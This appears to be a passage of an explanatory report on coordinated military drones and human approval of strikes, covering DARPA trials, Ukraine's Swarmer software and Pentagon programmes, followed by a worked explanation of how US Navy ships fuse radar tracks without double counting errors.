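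The figure of 3.1 per cent should be treated with some caution. It comes from only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system over four years, and an ordinary infantry officer would likely have found the job harder. Four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a model to estimate visual workload, although the job was largely visual. The noise meter failed in every shift. Some errors probably overstated the workload instead, because stress raises the heart rate and made the commanders' physical effort look greater than it was.

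Workload is also a poor guide to success. Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed their missions, but they give no scores for mission completion. In the last shift, a commander ordered five drones to deal with a target that needed several at once, and only one took off.

The swarm had one commander, but other people watched for safety hazards, ran the dispatcher, told the commander what to do next and swapped the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. An army could automate or combine some of these jobs, but a swarm of this kind would still need a sizeable crew on the ground.

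### An opponent who learns

In 2016 DARPA hoped to finish CODE with a mission against "an active, unpredictable adversary." The simulated enemies at Yuma could move, jam and shoot. But in its accounts of the flights, DARPA mentions no human team assigned to learn the aircraft's habits and exploit them.

In the OFFSET trials, DARPA stuck printed tags, similar to the square codes that phones scan, on buildings and boxes around the town to represent civilians, clues, bombs and enemy fighters. Some tags had short-range radios and could "neutralise" a vehicle that came too close, which then had to stop its task until a medic revived it. These tags stopped many vehicles before they got far into the town, and DARPA's staff altered them between shifts. However, the tags could not simulate a human enemy who follows a drone home, pretends to be a civilian or puts out a decoy.

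The tags also made recognition much easier than it would be in combat. A camera either read the code or missed it, and a table supplied the meaning. Scheidt and colleagues planned a similar shortcut for CODE. They would insert simulated targets into the data after the aircraft's recognition software had processed the camera images, so the CODE software would receive a finished target report and the recognition software would never have to identify the simulated target. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that misidentified things could add to the commander's work. He could not easily have checked for himself, because the team had found live video of little use outdoors in earlier exercises, with poor images and too little bandwidth.

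Before the main tests, Scheidt and colleagues warned that adversaries would probably watch how an autonomous system behaves and design responses that statistical testing cannot uncover. An engineer can run thousands of trials with random targets and jamming and still miss the sequence a clever opponent would choose.

Suppose an opponent notices that each of the two drones flies to the nearest contact whenever they lose their link. He can put a cheap dummy at contact 1, jam the link and move his real vehicle past as contact 2 while both drones inspect the dummy. Every component has worked as designed, and in a test with random jamming this failure would look like occasional bad luck. Two human crews could be fooled the same way, but they would probably change their habits after a few failures, while the drones would repeat the mistake until somebody rewrote the rule.

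Software that learns from experience might adapt as the crews do, and Scheidt and colleagues thought that autonomous systems would need it against clever adversaries. But a system that changes its responses may no longer behave as it did when engineers tested it. An opponent could also feed a drone a false position of his choosing, an attack that researchers have studied in simulation. This is harder to deal with than the steady drift that CODE's testers used.

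### After the programmes ended

The Navy's aviation command took over the CODE software in 2019 and offered it to the rest of the armed forces. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, used it to fly the Avenger, a jet-powered drone. GA-ASI (2022), the company's aircraft division, describes a flight on 28 January 2022 in which one real Avenger and five simulated ones searched for a simulated adversary over southern California. The software chose which aircraft would respond, according to Monch's *Swarm Autonomously Selects Aircraft to Prosecute Target*.

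OFFSET was due to appear at an Army experiment in Georgia in early 2022 (DefenseMirror, *DARPA’s OFFSET Project*). By February 2026 the Air Force was testing a newer government software kit on an Avenger (GA-ASI, 2026).

Later Air Force trials with crewed fighters used far smaller groups than the 174 vehicles in OFFSET. Hodges (2025), in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, describes an exercise in Florida in which the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two Valkyries, semi-autonomous jet drones. The tasks were also very different. OFFSET's commanders worked in a room and directed slow vehicles around a few streets, while the fighter pilots were flying and practising air combat.

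## One operator and several coordinated drones in Ukraine and the United States

In 2024, Ukrainian units began using drones that coordinate with each other in combat, in groups far smaller than those in DARPA's trials. The best-known software for this comes from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. The Pentagon is still testing such software and plans a new command for unmanned systems. Swarmer and American officials both insist that a person makes the most important decisions, but they are less clear about when that person decides to attack and how much the decision covers.

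### A bombing mission with three drones

The fullest independent account of a Swarmer mission is To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025 that the Greek newspaper republished. A Ukrainian officer described a common mission in which a reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs attack a Russian trench. The operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones then coordinate to determine which bomber will release its bombs and when. They can change the plan if one runs low on battery.

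The order in which the bombers attack can greatly affect how many are lost. Software of this kind weighs each drone's location, payload and chance of survival, according to Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*. Suppose bomber A is one minute from the trench and has a 50 per cent chance of getting through, while bomber B is three minutes away and has an 80 per cent chance. The second bomber goes in only if the first is lost. In either order, the chance that one gets through is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 90 per cent. But sending A first loses an average of 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6 drones per mission, while sending B first loses 0.2 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.3. Sending the nearer bomber first makes sense only if the target is likely to move.

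Such a mission takes three people: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. The officer said it would take nine without the software. One operator may fly the whole group, but the crew still has one person for each drone, down from three. The saving matters to Ukraine because Russia has far more soldiers. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) also links a shortage of people to the way Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns a single pilot to a raid by five bombers.

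Ukraine uses a simpler form of group control to deliver supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and software plots routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly there without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies each one by hand in the final minutes. This probably works because the drones arrive one at a time. If five arrived together, the operator would face the same problem as the Predator pilot with four aircraft.

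### Who confirms the target

The officer's description of the bombing mission can be read in two ways. The operator may give the command to engage once the drones have found the trench, which would keep a human in the loop. Or the operator may give it beforehand, to take effect whenever the drones find an enemy position. In that case the software determines what counts as an enemy position, and nobody checks the result before the drones drop their bombs.

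Swarmer told the Journal that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger, which fits both meanings. Fink and Westlake say more definitely that the operator studies the pictures from the drones, confirms the target and makes the final decision. However, they develop the software themselves and were describing a model for NATO to adopt. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, described the arrangement more loosely: "You set the target and the drones do the rest."

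Fink and Westlake write that Ukrainian forces have worked out their own thresholds for when information is reliable enough to act on, and that many of these apply only to one unit or one type of mission, so practice probably varies.

Even an operator who confirms every target gives up some control over timing. If the drones release their bombs two minutes after the confirmation, soldiers in the trench may have surrendered or medics may have arrived. Unlike a Reaper crew, which watches a single aircraft's video, the operator of a coordinated group may be watching a feed that doesn't show the trench when this happens.

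### When the radio links fail

Jamming can cut off satellite navigation, the operator's link to the drones, or the drones' links to one another. Drones that lose satellite navigation need another way to find their position, such as comparing the ground below with stored images. Flying without GPS does not protect a drone's communications from jamming. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine calls its cargo drones invulnerable to electronic warfare because they fly without GPS, but it also says secure communications keep them on course.

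The links between drones are the hardest to jam because the drones are close together. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a neighbouring drone is 100 metres away and an operator with an equally powerful transmitter is 10 kilometres away, the neighbour's signal arrives (10,000 / 100)² = 10,000 times stronger. A jammer strong enough to drown out the operator's signal may therefore leave the drones able to exchange messages.

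The drones could then probably still coordinate an attack but not get the operator's approval for it. If the operator has to confirm the target, they must wait, turn back or try to regain contact, but they can carry on if the operator gave the command beforehand. In the American case, Directive 3000.09 would limit them to targets that a person had already selected.

Continuing a mission after losing communications is riskier when the original information was poor. Fink and Westlake warn that there may be little chance to correct that information once communications begin to fail, and that autonomy can speed up the consequences of a mistake. If a friendly unit has moved into a trench that the enemy held an hour earlier, drones with no link to headquarters will not receive that update.

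### What the mission figures show

Fink and Westlake are also the source of the most quoted figure, that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. That is about 110 a day up to the end of September 2026. A "supported" mission could be a flight by a single drone, so the total may include many missions with no coordination between drones.

SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, which drew on the Journal's report, gave an earlier figure of more than 10,000 missions. The officer in the Journal's report said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times in about a year. At that rate, about 400 units would be needed to fly 100,000 missions in two and a half years. Use may have grown that quickly, or the company may count missions generously.

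Independent reports describe small groups of drones. The officer usually flew three and knew of units that had flown eight, and Kupriienko said tests had reached 25. In September 2025 Swarmer was preparing to test more than 100. Eleven months later, Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis from a Ukrainian military news site, still cited groups of three, eight or 25 drones and described their use in combat as tactical. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research centre, told the Journal that the operations fell short of what many would call a full swarm, but that even a little autonomous teamwork would be impressive.

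At one stage, drones running the software exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network, a problem that gets worse quickly as groups grow. If each drone sends a separate message to every other, a group of n drones sends n × (n − 1) messages in each round, which is 6 for three drones, 56 for eight and 600 for 25. Broadcasting each message to the whole group takes far fewer messages, but the drones then have to share a channel. The software also makes each drone more expensive, a serious drawback for an army that loses so many of them.

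The results are harder to judge. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says group control doubled one battalion's cargo deliveries within a month, but does not give the numbers before or after. Hits and losses on Swarmer's bombing missions have not been publicly compared with those of separately piloted drones. The officer's staffing figures are the best evidence of a benefit, but they come from one user.

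### Automatic final approaches and mass launches

Automatic final approach guides a single drone, though people often confuse it with coordination between drones. A pilot flies the drone toward a vehicle and selects the vehicle on the screen, and software steers the last stretch. This helps because a low-flying drone often loses its radio link just before impact. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) calls this "last mile targeting" and discusses it separately from the control of swarms. The feature does not stop several drones from diving at the same vehicle.

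Drones in a mass launch can look even more like a swarm without acting as a group. Russia sends hundreds of Shahed long-range attack drones at Ukraine in one night, adding decoys and varying the routes to overload air defences. According to Militarnyi, each drone generally follows its assigned route, and there is no public evidence that the drones reassign targets in flight. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine used 117 small drones against bomber bases deep inside Russia. People had planned the coordination during 18 months of preparation, and the drones did not act as a group.

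If defenders shoot down the drone assigned to hit a fuel depot, another drone in a coordinated group can take over the task, whereas in a mass launch the depot survives unless the planners sent a spare. By this test, Russia uses large numbers of drones without much coordination, while Ukraine coordinates small numbers of them.

### The Orchestrator challenge

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon launched a competition for software that would let one person direct many unmanned vehicles of different types. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, runs it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The competition offered up to $100 million in awards for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" that turns spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for a fleet (DIU, 2026). Companies had 12 days to apply, and only those that complete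 one round can enter the next.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance for entrants. One tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait, unless a threat crosses a certain line on the map. Software has to fill in what the order leaves out, such as whether an unidentified contact is a threat and whether the vehicles should report, follow or attack a threat that crosses the line. If the software defaults to attacking, the order becomes a standing permission to fire, much like "weapons free" for an area, which the operator may not have intended.

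The guidance also requires the software to work when communications come and go, and to give operators a realistic picture of what they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control." A realistic picture is useful because an operator whose screen still shows a cancel button may believe he can stop an attack even though the drones stopped receiving his messages a minute ago.

The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a six-month competition in five phases, ending with finding and engaging targets. Daily Tribune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the later stages are meant to let systems carry out missions from "launch to termination." It is unclear from these descriptions who would approve an attack. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, called the human "the ethical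 decision maker" who must always understand what the system is doing and why. An operator who understands this may still be unable to stop the system in time.

By November the competition had outlasted its six-month schedule. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which restates the Pentagon's release of 19 November, reports that results will become public when the competition is complete. The head of operations for the Pentagon's unmanned systems effort said the software would cut operators' workload, but did not say that it would change who may order an attack.

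Two other American trials give some idea of which decisions need human approval. On 8 January, in the first "Swarm Forge" experiment, a leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost at once. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the leader would identify what needed to be hit, but Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. In August, soldiers at Fort Bragg in North Carolina tested drone swarms, autonomous trucks and mine detectors together. According to Oliverio's *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026), a turret for stopping hostile drones there needed a person's authorisation to act.

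### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon wants operating by 1 October 2027, is mainly a plan for buying drones and organising the people who use them. Vincent reports that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that normally belong to the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Pentagon needs legislation from Congress to create it. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that a planning team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command and that each service will set up its own component.

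The team's memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, called for discussing the new powers with Congress by the end of December and nominating a commander by 7 January. It described the mission as bringing the armed forces and industry together to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and keep them in supply. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has. The schedule looks optimistic, because Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, expects a long process for all the initiatives that the Pentagon announced alongside the command.

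This command is separate from a regional one of the same name that already exists. U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) announced the regional command in April for operations in Latin America and the Caribbean. Donovan ordered its creation after moving from the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to lead Southern Command.

Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a planned command that would give front-line units more say over procurement and money. This could indirectly affect engagements, because a unit that chooses its own software also chooses whether that software requires confirmation, and a unit under fire may prefer a product that requires it less often.

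### Whether engagement authority has moved

The three best-described arrangements divide the work in different ways.

| Decision | Swarmer bombing mission | Ukrainian cargo flight | Swarm Forge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to go or what to hit | Operator sets a zone | Operator marks an area | Operator designates the targets |
| Route | Reconnaissance drone | Software | Software |
| Which drone does what | The drones | All do the same job | Software |
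| Permission to attack | Operator, at a time that is unclear | None needed | Operator, by designating the targets |
| Final moments | Drones choose when to release | Operator flies by hand | Drones attack |

In all three, the software takes over work that pilots and navigators used to do, which does not require engagement authority.

A command to attack any enemy position in a zone is the doubtful case. A Reaper crew normally gets permission to strike a particular target. With a zone command, the operator still holds the authority to permit strikes, but uses it once, before anyone has seen the targets. If Ukrainian units work this way, the software now applies that permission to particular targets, whatever the operator's formal role.

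Supporters of faster delegation argue mainly that human operators may respond too slowly. A vehicle may stay in the open for less than a minute, and an operator handling several groups may not look at the right screen in time. Jamming strengthens the argument, because an enemy who can block the operator's approval can stop every attack that depends on it. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy called for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

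The argument for having a person approve each strike is that the person can catch mistakes. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems can spot a wrong recommendation in time. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Her warning applies as much to hurried approval as to delegation.

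To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the drones propose 100 targets, of which 95 are valid and five are mistakes. Waiting for approval lets 19 of the valid targets escape. A careful operator catches four of the five mistakes, while an overloaded operator catches only one.

| | Valid targets attacked | Mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Drones attack without approval | 95 | 5 |
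| Careful operator approves | 76 | 1 |
| Overloaded operator approves | 76 | 4 |

When operators review targets carefully, requiring their approval prevents four mistaken attacks but loses 19 valid targets. That is worthwhile if the mistakes would kill civilians or friendly soldiers, but not if the targets are incoming drones and the mistakes are birds. When operators are overloaded, requiring approval still loses 19 valid targets but prevents only one mistaken attack. An army that keeps human approval therefore has to limit how many drones each operator supervises, which reduces the savings in personnel.

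Approving each strike still seems practical for groups of three to eight drones. Two bombers attacking one trench need only one approval, and the drop from nine people to three came from automating flying and navigation. Approval would become a bottleneck if one operator directed dozens of drones against many targets, which no Ukrainian or American unit has publicly done in combat. Jamming is a better reason to delegate now, but it does not require letting drones attack anything in a zone. The operator can confirm a particular target while the link still works, then let the drones finish that attack on their own within a set area and time.

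## How the US Navy combines radar reports without multiplying errors

Drones that divide targets among themselves first have to agree on where the targets are. Little is public about how Swarmer's drones do this, but engineers have written in detail about how US Navy ships do it. Since the 1990s, the Navy has used a network called the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) to combine radar measurements from many ships and aircraft into one set of tracks. Combining measurements makes the tracks more accurate, but software that does it badly can turn one ship's small error into a mistake that every ship treats as certain.

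### What the ships share

The Navy's older datalinks, such as Link 11 and Link 16, carry finished tracks. The ships agree on which of them has the best track of an aircraft, and only that ship transmits it (Bath, *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*, 2002). Bath spent 14 years leading the engineers who developed the methods for the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which conceived the system in the early 1970s.

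CEC ships send one another the individual measurements behind their tracks: range, bearing, elevation and sometimes the target's speed toward or away from the radar. Every ship runs all the measurements through identical software, so each builds its own, nearly identical picture, according to Bath, Boswell and colleagues (2005), in *Detection Systems Information Fusion*. If a mountain hides an aircraft from one ship's radar, that ship can keep tracking it with measurements from the others.

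The shared measurements are good enough to guide a missile. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), APL's own account, describes a test near Puerto Rico in June 1994 in which the cruiser USS Anzio fired at a target drone using radar data from another cruiser, USS Cape St. George. In harder tests that followed, the drones flew just above the sea under cover of heavy radar jamming, and the missiles came close enough to destroy their targets "in almost all cases". APL, which designed the system and ran the tests, does not give the number of shots or misses. The trials show that a ship can hit a target with another ship's data, but not how reliably. The Navy was convinced, and CEC has been installed on more than 140 ships, aircraft and land vehicles, according to a note in a 2018 reprint of Bath's article.

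CEC automated sensing far more than the decision to shoot. After Anzio issued the order to engage, Cape St. George's radar automatically began measuring the target more often. APL planned for the network to recommend which ship should fire, but not to give the order. American commanders therefore accepted close cooperation between machines decades before the first cooperating drones, as long as the machines had no authority to engage.

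### Lining up the radars

Before combining measurements from two radars, the software has to convert them to the same coordinates and the same point in time. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) describes the same first step for connected cars that share sensor data.

Small misalignments matter at long range. If a ship's radar points 0.5 degrees away from where its software thinks it does, an aircraft 100 kilometres away appears in the wrong place by

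100,000 m × sin(0.5°) ≈ 870 m

Taking more measurements does not reduce a constant bias. If 100 measurements each have a typical random error of 100 metres, their average has a typical random error of 10 metres, but a constant bias of 870 metres is still 870 metres. If another ship has already located the aircraft to within 50 metres, the biased report looks like a second aircraft flying beside the first, and the software may start a false track for it.

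The Navy aligns radar reports through a process called "gridlock", in which software compares local and remote measurements and calculates a correction. If one ship's reports on twenty aircraft are all rotated half a degree in the same direction, a misaligned radar is a much more likely explanation than twenty undetected aircraft flying beside the first twenty. However, the software must match at least some aircraft correctly before it can measure the bias, and a large bias makes wrong matches more likely. The comparison also shows that two radars disagree, but not always which one is wrong.

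The clocks must also be aligned. An airliner moves about 250 metres in a second, so a one-second clock error would shift its reported position by that much. CEC equipment contains caesium clocks, which the network keeps within microseconds of one another, so this error is negligible.

### Matching reports to tracks

A radar echo does not usually carry a name. The software has to decide which aircraft each report belongs to, mostly from its position.

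Suppose two aircraft are flying along a line, and their tracks predict positions of 0 and 100 metres. The radar then reports aircraft at 60 and 170 metres. Matching the closest pair first, the report at 60 with the aircraft at 100, leaves the report at 170 for the aircraft at 0, a gap of 170 metres. Matching the reports to the aircraft in order gives gaps of 60 and 70 metres, which is far more plausible. Similar gaps in the same direction also suggest that the radar has a bias.

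Two mistakes are common. In a track swap, two tracks exchange their streams of reports. If one aircraft is friendly and the other hostile, Bath warns, a missile meant for the enemy may go to the friendly aircraft instead. Stricter matching reduces swaps but produces dual tracks, in which one aircraft appears as two. Crews may then fire missiles at an aircraft that does not exist, or stop trusting the display.

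Frequent updates reduce both mistakes because the longer a track goes without a report, the farther the aircraft can be from its predicted position. If an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second begins a turn at twice the acceleration of gravity just after a report, it will be about 40 metres from its predicted straight-line position after 2 seconds and about 1,900 metres from it after 14 seconds. Bath calculates that lengthening the wait between reports from 2 to 14 seconds makes the region that might contain the aircraft roughly three times as wide for an imprecise radar and five times as wide for a precise one.

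This is one reason for matching each new measurement to the shared track. It is hard to predict an aircraft's next position from a slow-sweeping airborne radar alone, but a ship's faster radar can supply measurements between the sweeps. According to Bath, matching this way reduces swaps by a factor of ten or more. If the designers cannot remove the biases between radars, however, it may be better for each radar to build its own track first, because its measurements are at least consistent with each other.

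### The gate

The software also needs a rule, called a gate, for rejecting reports that fit no track. The gate depends on how uncertain the track and the report are. Engineers measure this uncertainty by the variance, which is the average squared error. A variance of 100 square metres means a typical error of about 10 metres.

Suppose the predicted position has a variance of 100 along each of two axes, east–west and north–south, and so does a new report. If their errors are independent, the gap between them has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200 on each axis. The software calculates a score:

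score = (east–west gap)² / 200 + (north–south gap)² / 200

For normally distributed errors, the chance that a genuine report scores more than s is e^(−s/2). This chance is 1 per cent at s = 9.21, so a gate with that threshold keeps 99 per cent of genuine reports. A report 40 metres to the east scores 40² / 200 = 8.0 and passes, but one at 50 metres scores 12.5 and fails.

Even a well-set gate makes mistakes. If a radar follows 100 aircraft and measures each one every two seconds, the gate will reject about one genuine report every two seconds, so the software should not start a new track for every rejected report. When two aircraft are close together, the gate will also admit reports from the wrong one.

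Networks need stricter protection than single ships do against false tracks, such as those caused by waves or birds. If ten ships each produce one false track an hour and share them all, every crew sees ten an hour. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) found that a rate one ship could tolerate was often too high for a network, and added further checks to the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC).

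### Updating the track

Once a report has passed the gate, the software moves the track toward it. To decide how far, it forms a weighted average in which w is the weight of the new measurement:

new estimate = (1 − w) × prediction + w × measurement

If the prediction has variance P, the measurement has variance R and their errors are independent, the variance of the new estimate is

V = (1 − w)²P + w²R

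V is smallest where its slope is zero, at −2(1 − w)P + 2wR = 0. Solving for w gives

w = P / (P + R)

and putting this back into the formula for V gives

1/V = 1/P + 1/R

If both variances are 100, the measurement gets a weight, w, of 50 per cent and the new variance is 50. If the prediction is much more certain than the measurement, w is close to zero and the measurement barely changes the track.

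CEC does this with a Kalman filter, which extends the same calculation to position and velocity in three dimensions. Between reports, the filter predicts the aircraft's next position and adds some variance in case the aircraft turns. If a variance is set too low, a poor track gets too much weight. The formula also assumes that the prediction and the measurement do not share an error.

### Deciding what the aircraft is

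In CEC, one control ship can send every other ship the same identification rules. These rules may use an aircraft's speed, its position relative to borders and airways, and its replies to IFF signals. During the Puerto Rico tests, most tracks were labeled "unknown assumed friendly", while the target drone was labeled "unknown assumed enemy".

The Navy briefing *Cooperative Engagement Capability* (Alexander, 2018) lists consistent identification among the system's benefits. Consistency stops one ship from protecting an aircraft that another is about to shoot down. But it also means that a bad rule produces the same wrong label on every ship. If the rules treat any aircraft outside an airway as suspicious, several ships may show an airliner diverting around a storm as a possible enemy. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they all applied the same rule to the same measurements.

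A label can also become wrong after a correct identification. The software attaches the label to a track, so if it confuses the tracks of two aircraft, the label moves to the wrong one. Better position data does not show who is flying an aircraft, and in 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter.

Bath and colleagues wrote in 2005 that people still made most military identification decisions, with automatic systems such as CEC supplying one input. They thought people were better at using information that is hard to put into a formula, such as a voice report over the radio.

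### Counting the same report twice

The update formula has a serious weakness when ships share finished estimates. Suppose two ships hold the same estimate of an aircraft's position, with a variance of 100. Perhaps one copied it from the other. If they exchange estimates and treat them as independent, each calculates a new variance of 50. They do this five times:

100 → 50 → 25 → 12.5 → 6.25 → 3.1

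The estimate has not improved. If it was 20 metres too far north, averaging it with a copy of itself leaves it 20 metres too far north. The true variance is still 100, which means a typical error of 10 metres, but the software now reports a typical error of less than two metres.

Then a new radar measurement arrives with a variance of 100. It should get half the weight, but it gets only 3.1 / (3.1 + 100), or 3 per cent. If the track is 20 metres off and the measurement is exactly right, the update should move the track 10 metres toward the true position, but it moves it only 60 centimetres. On average, the update leaves a true variance of 94, where a correct one would have reduced it to 50.

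The new measurement may not even reach the update, because the gate uses the false variance too.

| | Honest variance of 100 | False variance of 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the gap on each axis | 200 | 103.1 |
| Score of a report 40 m off along one axis | 8.0, accepted | 15.5, rejected |
| Radius of the gate | 43 m | 31 m |
| Genuine reports rejected | 1% | 9% |
| Weight of an accepted report | 50% | 3% |

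A better radar makes the gate problem worse. If the new measurement has a variance of only 1, the correct gate has a radius of about 30 metres, but the false confidence shrinks it to six metres. The software would reject about 83 per cent of genuine reports from its most accurate radar. It might start a second track from the rejected reports, so the crew would see a new, unidentified track in the right place as well as the old one in the wrong place.

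Real trackers add variance whenever they predict ahead, so the variance they report eventually stops falling. But the true error keeps growing until the software accepts a new measurement.

Double counting is hard to notice when the same information arrives by different routes. *Treatment of Dependent Information in Multisensor Kalman Filtering and Data Fusion*, by Noack, Sijs and colleagues, describes a network in which station A sends its measurement to B and C. Each combines it with a measurement of its own and passes only the result to D. Both results contain A's measurement, but D cannot determine this from the messages.

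If all three measurements have a variance of 100, B and C each send an estimate with a variance of 50. D treats these estimates as independent and calculates a variance of 25 for their average. But that average is half A's measurement and a quarter each of B's and C's, so its variance is actually 25 + 6.25 + 6.25 = 37.5. Double counting A's measurement therefore makes D understate the variance, and it also makes the estimate less accurate than weighting all three measurements equally, which would give a variance of 33.3.

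Two stations can make related errors without exchanging anything. If both assume an aircraft will fly straight and it turns instead, their predictions will miss in the same direction. Noack and colleagues show that this happens even when the stations' earlier errors were independent.

*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) simulates a car and a truck that track a van approaching a junction and repeatedly exchange their estimates. When the software treated these estimates as independent, it tracked the van fairly well at first but overshot when the van turned, because it had overestimated its own accuracy and gave the new measurements too little weight. A more cautious method followed the turn. This was a single example, though the researchers consider the result typical.

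### Covariance intersection

The cautious method in the simulation was covariance intersection, which combines estimates safely when nobody knows how their errors are related. In its simplest form, the rule for each axis is

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two estimates and w is a weight between 0 and 1. This is the ordinary formula with one change: the two weights add up to 1, so the software cannot count more than one full estimate's worth of information. When two ships exchange copies of an estimate with a variance of 100, the result is 100 for any w. After five exchanges it is still 100, and a new measurement of equal quality still gets half the weight.

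Covariance intersection helps most when the estimates have different strengths. Radars usually measure range much more precisely than direction, so a ship to the west of an aircraft knows its east–west position best, while a ship to the south knows its north–south position best. Let their variances be (100, 400) and (400, 100), with the east–west figure first. Equal weights give

1/V = 0.5/100 + 0.5/400 = 0.00625, so V = 160

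on each axis. If the software assumed independence, it would get 1/100 + 1/400 = 0.0125, or 80.

The figure of 160 allows for the worst case. The combined east–west position gives 80 per cent of the weight to the western ship's estimate and 20 per cent to the southern ship's. Its true variance is 80 if the two ships' errors are independent and 144 if the errors always rise and fall together. Along a diagonal, the worst-case variance is 160, so no smaller figure would be safe in every direction with these weights.

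If the ships' errors really are independent, the software reports twice the true variance. The position estimate is the same in this example, but the software then gives the next measurement too much weight. A new measurement with a variance of 100 gets 62 per cent of the weight instead of the ideal 44 per cent, leaving a true variance of about 50 instead of 44. This loss is modest compared with the double-counting example, where the true variance stayed at 94 instead of falling to 50. The gate also covers 44 per cent more area than necessary, so it is more likely to admit a report from another aircraft.

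Covariance intersection loses more precision when ships have similar strengths. Ten independent estimates, each with a variance of 100 on each axis, should combine to give a variance of 10, but the method still gives 100. A commander who needs a variance below 50 before firing would gain nothing from the other nine ships. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method has no way to use independent information.

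### Reducing the price of caution

Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues show in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the tightest safe bound for two estimates when nothing is known about how their errors are related, though not necessarily for three or more. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) argues that the method is optimal when each estimate covers only part of what the system needs to estimate.

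Most attempts at improvement therefore start from something that is known. If any relationship between two ships' errors comes only from information they have shared, a method called inverse covariance intersection can add both ships' information and subtract the most they could have in common. In the example with two ships, the calculation on each axis is

1/V = 1/100 + 1/400 − 1/250 = 0.0085, so V ≈ 118

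where 250 is the average of 100 and 400. This recovers about half the accuracy lost to caution. But the guarantee depends on the assumption, and two trackers that both miss the same turn have related errors without having shared anything. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2025) continues this line of work.

Another approach, the largest ellipsoid method, takes the better ship's figure on each axis and reports (100, 100). Each figure is correct by itself, but the western ship's east–west error may be related to the southern ship's north–south error. If the two errors always rise and fall together, the true variance along a diagonal is 200, twice what the software reports. Forsling and colleagues warn that the method is safe only in restricted cases.

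Forsling and colleagues suggest that machine learning could show how errors are usually related, and *DIFNet* (2025) applies a neural network to sensors whose measurement errors have an unknown relationship. This could work well on routine patrols, but a relationship learned there may not hold in combat, where jamming can disturb several radars at once.

Forsling and colleagues conclude that researchers have not solved this problem after more than 25 years. Graf (2026) notes in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails when several machines work together. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still recommends covariance intersection when the relationship between the errors is unknown.

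### Choosing a remedy

Station D, in the network with A, B and C, has to combine three measurements, each with a variance of 100, without counting A's measurement twice.

| What D does | Reported variance | True variance |
|---|---|---|
| Treats B's and C's estimates as independent | 25 | 37.5 |
| Receives the three raw measurements | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Uses a record of origin to subtract A's share once | 33.3 | 33.3 |
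| Uses covariance intersection with equal weights | 50 | 37.5 |

Sharing raw measurements, as CEC does, removes the ambiguity because the software can use each measurement once. It also gives each ship a single prediction for the aircraft, instead of several that can all miss the same turn. It helps most with aircraft that manoeuvre. Bath shows that combining the measurements of two identical radars doubles the update rate and cuts the delay in following a turn to a quarter, whereas combining their finished tracks does not shorten the delay in either track.

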